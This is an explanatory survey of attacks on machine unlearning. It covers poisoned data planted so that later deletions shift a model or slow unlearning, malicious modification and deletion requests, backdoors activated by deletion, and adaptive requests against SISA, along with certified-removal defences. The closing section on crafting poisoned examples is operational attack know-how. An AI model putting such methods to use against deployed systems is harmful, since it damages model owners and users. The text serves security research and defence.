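# Attacks on machine unlearning through poisoned data and malicious deletion requests

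## What machine unlearning does and where an attacker can interfere

Machine unlearning, sometimes called selective forgetting, updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A typical reason to do this is a deletion request. For example, a person might ask a company to erase their photographs after it used them to train an image classifier. Deleting the files from a database is easy, but correcting the classifier is harder because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, still depend on the photographs. The forget set is the set of examples whose influence the model's owner has to remove.

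A deletion request can carry legal force. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which both give people a right to erasure. It cites the US Federal Trade Commission as evidence that the duty to erase can extend to trained models. It also cites 2020 draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warned that erasure might require an organisation to retrain or delete a model.

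Retraining without the photographs would certainly remove their influence, but it is expensive. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write that training a modern deep learning model can take up to several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Retraining may also be impossible. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) note that privacy rules can forbid an owner to keep the original data indefinitely, and that a complete archive may never have existed for a chatbot that learns from its conversations. People also usually send deletion requests one after another, rather than in the single batch that most methods assume (*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, 2025), so an owner who retrained for each request would pay the full cost every time.

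### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning methods try to reach the result of retraining at a lower cost, and they fall into two classes according to how close they come. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where the sign means "has the same distribution as". The definition compares distributions because training is random: two runs on the same data start from different parameters, process the examples in a different order and end with different models. Hence nobody can establish from the parameters alone whether an example took part in the training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that the distributions of models be identical. Mercuri and colleagues place the condition on predictions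 instead: at every input, the updated and the retrained model must have the same distribution of outputs.

Approximate unlearning only comes close to the retrained model. Some approximate methods carry a proven bound on the remaining difference, with two parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P(U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D \setminus D_f) \in T) + \delta,$$

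and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under unlearning than under retraining, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. A method with such a bound provides certified removal. Proofs of this kind generally need a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped training objective with no separate valleys, and deep neural networks do not have one. For them, the evidence that an approximate method works is mostly experimental.

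### The unlearning methods under attack

Five methods recur in the literature on attacks, and Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning Attacks*, describe them all. One is exact. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The owner splits the data at random into $S$ separate shards and trains one model $M_k$ on each, with no exchange between them. To classify an input $x$, the models vote:

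$$F(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{k=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}[M_k(x) = c],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A deleted example has influenced only one of these models, so the owner retrains that one, and for a single request the expected saving is a factor of $S$.

Slicing reduces retraining further. The owner divides each shard into $R$ slices, trains on the first, then on the first two, and so on, and stores the parameters before adding each slice. After a deletion, training resumes from the last state stored before the deleted example was added. With 50 slices and the same number of passes at every step, training on the full shard processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = 1{,}275$ slices, while a deletion from the last slice repeats only the final 50. This is the best case, and it reduces retraining by a factor of $(R+1)/2$, or 25.5 here. A deletion from the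 first slice requires retraining on the whole shard, as it would without slicing.

SISA reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data, and its advantage shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, changes to as few as 150 randomly distributed points have about a 99 per cent chance of affecting every shard. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the standard design's guarantee of exact unlearning holds only when people choose their requests without regard to the models the owner has released. SISA remains in use despite these limits, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) builds on it to remove whole classes from an image classifier.

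Two of the approximate methods come from Warnecke and colleagues and rest on the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. It estimates how the parameters $\theta$ of a trained model would change if an example joined or left the training data:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z, \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$, which gives how strongly and in which direction that example alone would shift the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and it measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their optimum. The formula as written describes adding an example, so its sign must be reversed for a deletion.

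For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every example. The training data are 2, 3, 4 and 11, and the loss on each example $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 5. The gradient on the example 11 is $5 - 11 = -6$, and each example contributes 1 to the second derivative, so $H = 4$. The estimated effect of deleting 11 is therefore $-6/4 = -1.5$, which gives an updated parameter of 3.5. Retraining on 2, 3 and 4 would give 3. The two differ because $H$ still includes the deleted example; with $H = 3$ the update would be exact. In a training set of a million examples, including one extra example in $H$ hardly matters. But for most losses the second derivative also changes as the parameters move, so the update would have some error even if $H$ excluded the deleted example.

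The second-order update applies the same idea to many examples at once, and to alterations as well as deletions. Let $Z$ be the affected examples, $\tilde{Z}$ their corrected versions and $\theta^*$ the parameters before the update. The new parameters are

$$\theta_u = \theta^* - H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)\Big).$$

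If $\tilde{Z}$ is empty, the formula describes a deletion. Otherwise, it describes a modification request, where someone asks the owner to replace an example with an altered version, such as an email with a credit card number blanked out. In the small model, replacing 11 with 7 gives a gradient difference of $-2 - (-6) = 4$ and an update of $-4/4 = -1$. The updated parameter is 4, which is exactly the mean of 2, 3, 4 and 7.

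The inverse Hessian is the costly part. For a model with $p$ parameters the matrix has $p^2$ entries, a trillion for a network of a million parameters, which is small by present standards. For neural networks, Warnecke and colleagues approximate the inverse and accept weaker guarantees. Their first-order update avoids the matrix by putting one small constant $\tau$, the unlearning rate, in its place:

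$$\theta_u = \theta^* - \tau\Big(\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)\Big).$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, deleting 11 moves the parameter from 5 to 4.4, well short of 3. With $\tau = 1/3$, deleting 11 moves it to 3. The formula doesn't give the right value of $\tau$, so the owner has to tune it against some measure of how thoroughly the influence has been removed.

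The last two methods use the history of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, goes through the data in small batches and subtracts a multiple of the gradient after each one. Unrolling SGD, as Qian and colleagues describe it, expands that sequence of steps in a Taylor series and keeps a simple correction, in which the owner computes the gradients of the forget set at the initial parameters and adds them back to the final parameters. This ignores how the deleted examples altered every later step. In amnesiac unlearning, the owner stores the parameter changes from batches containing data that someone may later want removed, then subtracts those changes on request. This also removes the contribution of the other examples in those batches.

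### What the attacker may control

All five methods take some of their input from people outside the organisation. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who contribute training data, people who may submit unlearning requests and people who only use the finished model, though one person can be all three. The one-parameter model is enough to show how much power each kind of access gives.

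An attacker may supply data before training. Suppose the honest data are 2, 3 and 4, with mean 3, and the attacker contributes 11 and $-5$. The mean of the five numbers is still 3, so inspecting the trained model reveals nothing wrong. Then the attacker asks the owner to delete the $-5$, and the parameter jumps to 5. Liu and colleagues call an attack preconditioned when the attacker plants harmful examples together with others that neutralise them, and later withdraws the neutralising ones. Preparation can also be used to slow down deletion. The attacker in *Hard to Forget* controls one or more user accounts, possibly fake ones, and makes small changes to the data they contribute so that erasing the data later will be slow.

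An attacker who controls the content of a request needs no preparation. In a modification request, the requester writes $\tilde{Z}$, which enters the update formula directly. A request to replace 11 with 51 would move the small model's parameter from 5 to 15. An owner would notice such a crude change, so Qian and colleagues limit their attacker to alterations $\delta_p$ that satisfy $\|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no single feature of an example, such as one pixel of an image, may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker can present the alteration as the removal of noise or private details. Related attacks submit data that resemble training examples but that the owner never used, which works only if the owner fails to check.

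The most restricted attacker can only choose which genuine data to delete. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, study this case alongside modification requests. Their attacker has access to $P$ training examples and decides for each whether to request its deletion, which gives $2^P$ possible forget sets. In the small model, an attacker who can delete two of the four numbers can lower the mean to 2.5 by removing 4 and 11, or raise it to 7.5 by removing 2 and 3. Honest retraining would produce the same results, so exact unlearning offers no protection. Checking that the data belong to the training set does not help either.

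Liu and colleagues divide malicious requests only by whether the attacker prepared the training data. This places forged requests close to selective deletions of genuine data, although an owner can detect forged requests by comparing them with the stored training set. The division by what the attacker controls separates them.

### What the attacker may want

An attacker may aim to make deletions consume as much computation as possible. Marchant and colleagues study this aim and compare it with that of a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website with traffic. They target a certified-removal algorithm that falls back on full retraining when its error bound grows too large.

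An attacker may instead want to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines deletion requests that are meant to do this but look much like legitimate ones. The attacker may also want an error on one chosen input and no visible effect elsewhere. Qian and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that misreads a stop sign after a malicious request.

A backdoor lets an attacker cause errors on demand by adding a hidden trigger to an input. The trigger is a pattern $\Delta$, such as a small sticker in a photograph. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) formalises a backdoored classifier $F$ as one that assigns a clean input $x$ to its correct class but assigns $x + \Delta$ to a class the attacker has picked. Ordinary backdoors are active as soon as training ends, but unlearning allows the attacker to keep one dormant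 during the owner's tests and activate it afterwards with a deletion request.

Attackers can also have other aims. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker picks a target model, for example one that treats a particular group unfairly, and chooses deletion requests that bring the parameters as close to it as possible. Liu and colleagues also survey attacks that extract private information about the deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. These attacks threaten the person who requested the deletion more than the users of the classifier.

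### The difference from attacks at test time

Evasion attacks, the best-known attacks on classifiers, alter the input. For example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to an image of a stop sign, and the unchanged model misclassifies the image for as long as the pattern is there. An unlearning attack changes the model's parameters instead. Qian and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot alter the target image when the classifier processes it. Once the owner has carried out the deletion request, the model misclassifies that image for anyone who submits it, until the owner repairs or replaces the model.

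Classical data poisoning also changes the parameters, but it does so during training, so the owner may find the damage by testing the new model before release. A later deletion request changes a model that has already passed its tests. Attacks that change parameters can still overlap with evasion. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also place the trigger in the input at test time. Deletion may also make evasion easier, and *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) examines how susceptible models are to adversarial inputs after unlearning.

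### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

An attack that requires the classifier's exact parameters is less alarming than one that works without knowledge of the model. White-box attackers know the model and its data, though papers differ on exactly how much they know. Marchant and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the random noise the owner adds during training, while Qian and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the system. Few real attackers would have such access, and researchers assume it mainly to find the worst case.

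Grey-box attackers have part of this knowledge. In *Hard to Forget*, they know the model's architecture (its type and layout) but don't have its parameters or other people's data, so they must gather substitute data from the same or a similar source. Black-box attackers know neither the architecture nor the parameters. In Qian and colleagues' attack, they train substitute networks, craft malicious requests against them, and submit those requests to the real model's owner, hoping that requests that work on the substitutes will also work on the real model.

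Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants errors on chosen inputs, an attempt succeeds when the updated model assigns the target input to the class the attacker picked. For a backdoor, the rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to that class. The rate means little without a baseline, because deleting the same amount of data at random also changes some predictions. It does not suit attacks meant to increase the computation that unlearning requires, so for those Marchant and colleagues measure how soon the owner has to retrain.

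## What unlearning guarantees promise and what they leave unprotected

Certified removal limits how well anyone can tell an updated model from one retrained without the forget set. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it with the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ inequality given above and require it to hold for every training set, every deleted example and every set of possible models. The guarantee therefore covers malicious deletions as fully as honest ones. Malicious requests can still harm an owner who has this guarantee, because the inequality does not limit how long a deletion takes or what errors a correct deletion can cause.

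### How certified removal works for a linear model

Guo and colleagues' algorithm applies to linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Even if a deletion moves the weights close to those that retraining would give, the remaining difference can reveal that the deleted example was used in training. Suppose each training example has one non-zero feature that no other example shares. A model that never saw a particular example gives that example's feature a weight of exactly zero. If an approximate deletion leaves a weight of 0.001, anyone who reads the weights learns that the example was in the training data. The algorithm therefore uses random noise to hide the remaining difference.

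The owner adds the noise during training. For $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the owner draws a random vector $b$, whose components are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + b^\top w.$$

The middle term, regularisation, penalises large weights and ensures that the objective has a single minimum. The last term shifts that minimum by a random amount.

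When a request arrives to delete an example $(x, y)$, the owner computes its contribution to the gradient, $\Delta = \lambda w + \nabla \ell(w^\top x, y)$, and the Hessian $H$ of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights are

$$w^- = w + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

This is the influence-function update with the deleted example left out of $H$. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian is the same at all weights, so the update gives exactly the retrained weights, as it did in the one-parameter model with $H = 3$. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the update leaves a small error.

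To track this error, the owner uses the gradient of the new objective at the updated weights. This leftover gradient is zero only at the retrained optimum. The owner keeps an upper bound $\beta$ on its length, which starts at zero and grows with each deletion:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \|X\|_2\, \|H^{-1}\Delta\|_2\, \|XH^{-1}\Delta\|_2.$$

$X$ is the matrix of remaining examples, scaled so that each has length at most 1, and $\|X\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector. The constant $\gamma$ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change and equals 1/4 for logistic regression.

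Finally, the owner compares $\beta$ with a threshold and retrains from scratch, with fresh noise, if

$$\beta > \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\log(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

Otherwise, the owner applies the fast update. The threshold comes from a proof that noise with standard deviation $\sigma = cr/\varepsilon$ hides any leftover gradient of length up to $r$, with $\delta = 1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$. Solving the second equation for $c$ and the first for $r$ gives the formula.

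For example, if $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the square root is about 4.39, so the threshold is about 0.23 for $\sigma = 1$ and 2.3 for $\sigma = 10$. If every deletion added 0.001 to $\beta$, the owner could make 228 fast updates with the smaller noise and 2,280 with the larger.

More noise and stronger regularisation both postpone retraining, but they also make the classifier less accurate. On LSUN, a set of a million scene photographs, Guo and colleagues chose settings that allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, and accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent.

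### Running time lies outside the guarantee

The definition of certified removal doesn't limit how much computation a deletion may take. An owner who retrained from scratch after every request would satisfy it with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. The evidence that certified removal saves time comes from experiments. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a deletion took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds of training, for a classifier of handwritten digits, and 0.48 seconds, compared with 124, on LSUN.

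These savings depend on how rarely $\beta$ crosses the threshold, which depends on the data. When Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by how far deleting each one would move the weights, oddly shaped digits ranked highest and typical ones lowest. Marchant and colleagues point out that the algorithm cannot guarantee any saving over full retraining, and their slow-down attack exploits this. If each deletion of an attacker's example added 0.1 to $\beta$ in the illustration above, the third deletion would trigger retraining at $\sigma = 1$, instead of the 229th. The unlearning guarantee would still hold, because retraining preserves it.

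The owner also retrains earlier than the true error requires. Guo and colleagues found that the computed bound $\beta$ was several orders of magnitude tighter than a worst-case bound that ignores the data, but still far above the actual leftover gradient. An attacker can therefore force retraining by raising $\beta$, even if the updated weights remain accurate.

Mercuri and colleagues describe a speed guarantee from earlier work, under which an unlearning algorithm is "strong" if the time for each update grows at most logarithmically with the number of updates. An algorithm can have certified removal without this guarantee.

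### A correct deletion can cause an error

Even instant and perfect unlearning can help an attacker. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and classifies an input by a majority vote among the $k$ stored examples closest to it. The owner deletes an example by erasing it from storage, which Guo and colleagues note takes constant time and meets their definition with $\varepsilon = 0$.

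Suppose a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 3$ receives a target input whose three nearest neighbours belong to classes A, A and B, and whose fourth nearest belongs to B. The classifier predicts A by two votes to one. If an attacker who contributed one of the two A examples has it deleted, the nearest three become A, B and B, and the prediction changes to B. Rebuilding the classifier from the remaining data also gives B, so if A was the right answer, a perfect deletion has caused an error. The size of the training set makes no difference, because only the four nearest examples affect the result.

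When training is random, certified removal even implies a minimum success rate for such an attack. Let $p$ be the probability that a retrained model misclassifies the target. Applying the inequality to the models that classify it correctly gives

$$P(\text{updated model misclassifies the target}) \ge 1 - e^{\varepsilon}(1-p) - \delta.$$

With $p = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the right-hand side is about 0.73. It rises toward 0.9 as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ approach zero. A stronger guarantee therefore makes the unlearned model reproduce the retrained model's errors more closely.

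Deleting a few data points can change a statistical result. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) tested whether dropping a small part of a study's sample could overturn its conclusion. In a Mexican study of microcredit, removing one of 16,500 observations reversed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of the US health programme Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1 per cent of the sample reversed the sign of the estimated effect on some health outcomes. Some results in other studies held after 10 per cent of the sample was removed.

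A large sample does not remove this sensitivity. Suppose a million measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. Yet deleting the largest 1 per cent of the measurements lowers the mean by about 0.027 and makes it negative. Deleting the same share of a hundred million measurements would lower the mean by the same amount, despite the smaller standard error, because the shift depends on the share deleted and the spread of the data. Broderick and colleagues likewise trace the sensitivity to an effect that is small relative to the noise in the data, and find that the sensitivity can arise without outliers and even when the statistical model is correct. For a classifier, the comparable case is an input close to the boundary between two classes.

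Finding the right examples to delete by trial would be slow. There are more than a billion ways to choose four observations from 400, and Broderick and colleagues calculate that testing them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. Instead, they compute how the result would respond to a small change in each observation's weight, rank the observations, and drop those with the largest effect in the desired direction. Rerunning the analysis once without these observations shows how far the result actually moves. An attacker with access to a classifier and its training data could apply the same method to the model's score on a target input.

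Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, adapt this approximation to forget sets. For a forget set of size $|S|$ in a training set of size $n$, they prove that the approximation's error is of order $(|S|/n)^2$, while the effect being approximated is typically of order $|S|/n$. The proof assumes a strictly convex loss and covers only small forget sets. They aim to identify examples with so little influence that the owner need not run unlearning on them, and they find many in both image and text data. An owner who sees only ordinary deletions may therefore underestimate what carefully chosen ones can do.

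### Two bounds on the effect of a request

A bound that covers every possible forget set would protect against chosen deletions too, and Zhao and colleagues prove one. Let $\theta^*_D$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss on a training set $D$ of size $N$. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\|\theta^*_D - \theta^*_{D \setminus D_f}\|_2 \le \frac{2L|D_f|}{MN}.$$

Moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the loss on any example by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. Moving them a distance $r$ from the minimum of the average loss raises that loss by at least $Mr^2/2$, where $M$ is the strong-convexity constant.

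The bound follows from these two conditions. Suppose deletion moves the optimum by $r$. At the new optimum, the average loss on the full data is at least $Mr^2/2$ higher than before. This increase must come from the deleted examples, because the combined loss of the retained examples is lowest at the new optimum. The deleted examples can add at most $Lr|D_f|/N$, so $Mr^2/2 \le Lr|D_f|/N$, and solving for $r$ gives the bound.

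For example, let $L = 1$, $M = 0.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, and let an attacker delete 100 examples. The parameters can move by at most $200/1{,}000 = 0.2$. If the model is linear and no input is longer than 1, no input's score can change by more than 0.2. Any input whose score is more than 0.2 from the decision boundary therefore keeps its class, whichever 100 examples the attacker picks, but inputs closer to the boundary could change class. The theorem assumes exact retraining, so an owner who uses an approximate method must also allow for its error.

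The slope of a strongly convex loss grows without limit, so the theorem's two conditions can both hold only over a bounded range of parameters. In the one-parameter model with data 2, 3, 4 and 11, restricting $\theta$ to values between 2 and 11 gives $L = 9$ and $M = 1$. The bound on how far one deletion can move $\theta$ is then $18/4 = 4.5$, while deleting the 11 moves it by 2.

Deep networks fail the strong-convexity condition. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions or the loss. A network can therefore have several equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one. No positive $M$ satisfies the condition, and the bound grows without limit as $M$ approaches zero. The effect of a malicious deletion on a deep network therefore has to be measured experimentally, which Zhao and colleagues also do.

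Qian and colleagues offer a theorem about modification requests instead. Suppose an attacker alters $P$ examples with $d$ features each, changing no feature by more than $\epsilon$, and the owner applies the second-order update. Let $\tilde D$ be the altered training set, and $\theta^*$ and $\theta_u$ the parameters before and after the update. Their Theorem 3.1 is

$$\|\nabla\ell(\tilde D;\theta_u) - \nabla\ell(D;\theta^*)\|_2 \le \xi_1^2\,\xi_2\,d^2\epsilon^2P^2\,\|H^{-1}\|_2^2.$$

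The constant $\xi_1$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the example, and $\xi_2$ limits how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters. Since the right-hand side grows with $\epsilon$, Qian and colleagues conclude that larger modifications make a model less robust.

That conclusion doesn't follow from an upper bound, because the left-hand side may stay small while the bound rises. The left-hand side is also the wrong quantity for measuring an attack. At a fully trained optimum, $\nabla\ell(D;\theta^*)$ is zero, so the left-hand side measures how far the update falls short of the optimum for the altered data, not how far the predictions move.

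In the one-parameter model, the Hessian never changes, so $\xi_2 = 0$ and the bound is zero for a modification of any size. Replacing 11 with 51 moves the parameter from 5 to 15. (The theorem requires that no example be longer than 1. Dividing all the numbers by 100 meets this condition without affecting the argument.) The update is exact, but the requester has still changed the model as intended. Evidence that Qian and colleagues' attack succeeds must therefore come from their experiments.

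### Certified unlearning for deep networks

Guo and colleagues' method does not support non-convex losses, so it cannot remove data from a whole deep network. They suggest extracting features with a network trained on public data and allowing deletions only from a linear classifier trained on those features. If the network must learn from private data too, they train it with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit each example's influence on the result. On photographs of house numbers, at $\varepsilon \approx 0.1$, a linear classifier on top of such a private network reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

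Theorists assume convexity mainly to obtain a unique minimum. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its proofs could extend to some non-convex losses if deletion leaves the minimum in the same valley and the loss is strongly convex there. An attacker might choose a forget set that breaks these conditions. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another approach, a 2024 method that adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian $H$ so that the result is invertible even where the loss surface is flat or curves downwards.

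Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, object that earlier non-convex methods all require a smooth loss, which excludes many networks, and that the 2024 method also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a unique optimum. Their own method makes no assumption about the loss. The owner continues training on the retained data alone, with noise at every step. One version first shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most $C_0$ and then repeats

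$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\Pi_{C_1}(g_t) + \xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ are the parameters after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient. The operator $\Pi_{C_1}$ shortens any gradient longer than $C_1$, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is normal noise. After $T$ steps, the result satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound if the variance of the noise is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\eta T)^2.$$

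The noise needed per step is lowest at $T = C_0/(\eta C_1)$. For example, with $C_0 = 10$, $C_1 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the minimum is at 1,000 steps. Stopping after 100 steps or continuing to 10,000 would require about three times the noise variance per step.

None of these quantities depends on which examples people ask to delete. The owner can fix the number of steps in advance, and there is no error threshold that poisoned data could push the model across. This removes the mechanism behind the slow-down attack on Guo and colleagues' algorithm. The theorem does not limit how much further training the owner may need to recover accuracy lost to the noise.

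Koloskova and colleagues also use a different reference point for their guarantee, mainly comparing the updated model with the result of running the same noisy procedure on a model trained without the forget set. The guarantee gives no protection if leaving out the forget set makes that reference model misclassify a target.

Methods that depend on the Hessian can still take longer on some data than on others. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes a certified method for models such as logistic regression and analyses how much work it needs. Unlearning is easy if a model trained without the deleted data still predicts them well, because the old and new optima are then close. An attacker trying to slow this method would look for examples that a model trained on the remaining data predicts badly.

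*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Newton-style updates, noisy gradient descent and noisy fine-tuning among the certified methods for non-convex models. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested such claims on image and text data. In each run, they trained a model on the retained data and a random half of a set of candidate batches, then had the algorithm unlearn that half. An auditor guessed from the final model which batches it had been trained on, and more accurate guesses meant that $\varepsilon$ had to be larger.

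The audit found only very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for two certified methods, model clipping (another version of Koloskova and colleagues' method) and rewind-to-delete. For methods without guarantees, including Hessian-based unlearning, the lower bounds often exceeded 50. A guarantee that weak would be meaningless in practice, since $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A small lower bound is consistent with a guarantee but does not prove it. Because the audit measures what the final model reveals about deleted data, a good result is not evidence that a method resists malicious deletion requests.

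### Requests that depend on published models

Many proofs, including the one behind SISA's guarantee, assume that requesters ignore the models the owner has released. An attacker who studies the classifier before deciding what to delete breaks this assumption. Koloskova and colleagues' definition covers sequences of deletions only if they are non-adaptive, meaning that nobody chooses a request in response to an earlier model.

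*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows how SISA, which retrains only the affected shards, fails against adaptive deletion requests. Suppose the training data contain two copies of each of 300 examples, and the owner splits all 600 at random across three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for any example it stores and a dummy answer for the rest. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300 examples.

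The classifier gets an example right only when its two copies are in different shards, so the attacker can identify these examples by querying the classifier and looking at its predictions. The attacker then deletes both copies of each one. About 100 examples remain, each with both copies in the same shard. Each receives one correct vote and two dummy votes, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would redistribute the copies, and the classifier would then get about 67 of the 100 right.

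*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* also reports tests on ensembles of neural networks trained on three image datasets, with every shard's model made public. The attacker guesses that each training example belongs to the shard whose model is most confident of its correct label, then deletes the examples assigned to half of the shards. After full retraining, the targeted shards' models would be less accurate than the others half of the time. With SISA, the frequency differed detectably from one half, so the updated models did not follow the distribution of retrained ones and the unlearning was not exact. The tests do not show that an attacker can cause a chosen misclassification.

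As a remedy, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* proposes hiding the random choices made during training, such as the assignment of examples to shards. If the published outputs are differentially private with respect to those choices, a guarantee for non-adaptive requests also holds for adaptive ones, with somewhat weaker parameters. The paper acknowledges that the constants are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In its experiments, however, adding modest noise during training defeated the test on every dataset, with a limited loss of accuracy.

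This remedy has a cost of its own. Each published prediction reveals a little about the random choices, and once the total reaches a limit the owner must retrain fully. If the total privacy parameter is $\varepsilon$ and each prediction uses $\varepsilon'$, the owner can answer at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\varepsilon'^2 \ln(1/\delta)} \right\rfloor$$

predictions between retrainings. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, chosen here for illustration, this allows only 33 predictions. Anyone who can query the model could then force retraining without deleting anything.

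Algorithms that use no randomness, or that draw it only after a request arrives, are safe from adaptive requests without this remedy. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* counts Guo and colleagues' method among them, but this is doubtful for the algorithm described above. The model owner draws the noise $b$ during training and keeps it through later updates, so a requester who has seen the published weights may choose deletions that depend on $b$.

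Even a guarantee for adaptive requests may protect less than it appears to. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) constructs an algorithm that satisfies a stricter version of the adaptive definition but still exposes deleted records in the models released after the deletion. To extend non-adaptive guarantees to adaptive requests, the paper therefore relies on differential privacy for the training records rather than for the random choices made during training.

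## Poisoned data that makes deletion expensive

In Marchant and colleagues' slow-down attack, the attacker plants examples whose deletion raises the error bound $\beta$ in Guo and colleagues' algorithm much faster than an ordinary deletion would, so the owner has to retrain more often. The attacker doesn't need the classifier to make mistakes, so an owner who tests its accuracy before release may see nothing unusual.

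### How the attacker crafts the examples

Let $D_{\text{cln}}$ be the honest training data and $D_{\text{psn}}$ the attacker's examples. The function $C(\hat h, D_{\text{psn}})$ estimates how much computation the owner will need to remove those examples from the trained model $\hat h$. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{D_{\text{psn}}} C(\hat h, D_{\text{psn}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h = \mathbb{E}[A(D_{\text{cln}} \cup D_{\text{psn}})], \quad g_j(D_{\text{psn}}) \le 0.$$

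Under the first condition, $\hat h$ is the model the owner will get by training on the honest and poisoned data together. It is an average because the attacker cannot see the random noise the owner adds. The functions $g_j$ limit how far the attacker may alter the examples, since the owner may inspect them.

Choosing the poisoned examples is a two-level optimisation problem, because training is itself an optimisation and every change to the examples changes the model it produces. To evaluate one candidate set exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it. Marchant and colleagues consider an exact solution infeasible and look for a good approximate one.

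They simplify the problem in three ways. They replace the average model with the model that training would give without noise. They let the attacker start from genuine examples and change only the features, so an image labelled 3 keeps that label. They also require each altered example to stay within a distance $r$ of its original, with every feature in its valid range.

The attacker can then use projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising under limits. At each step, the attacker calculates how changing each feature would affect the estimated compute needed for deletion, and moves every example in the direction that increases it. If the increase is too small for the length of the step, the attacker halves the step and tries again. The attacker moves any example that now breaks a limit back to the nearest permitted point. Ten steps were enough to find good solutions.

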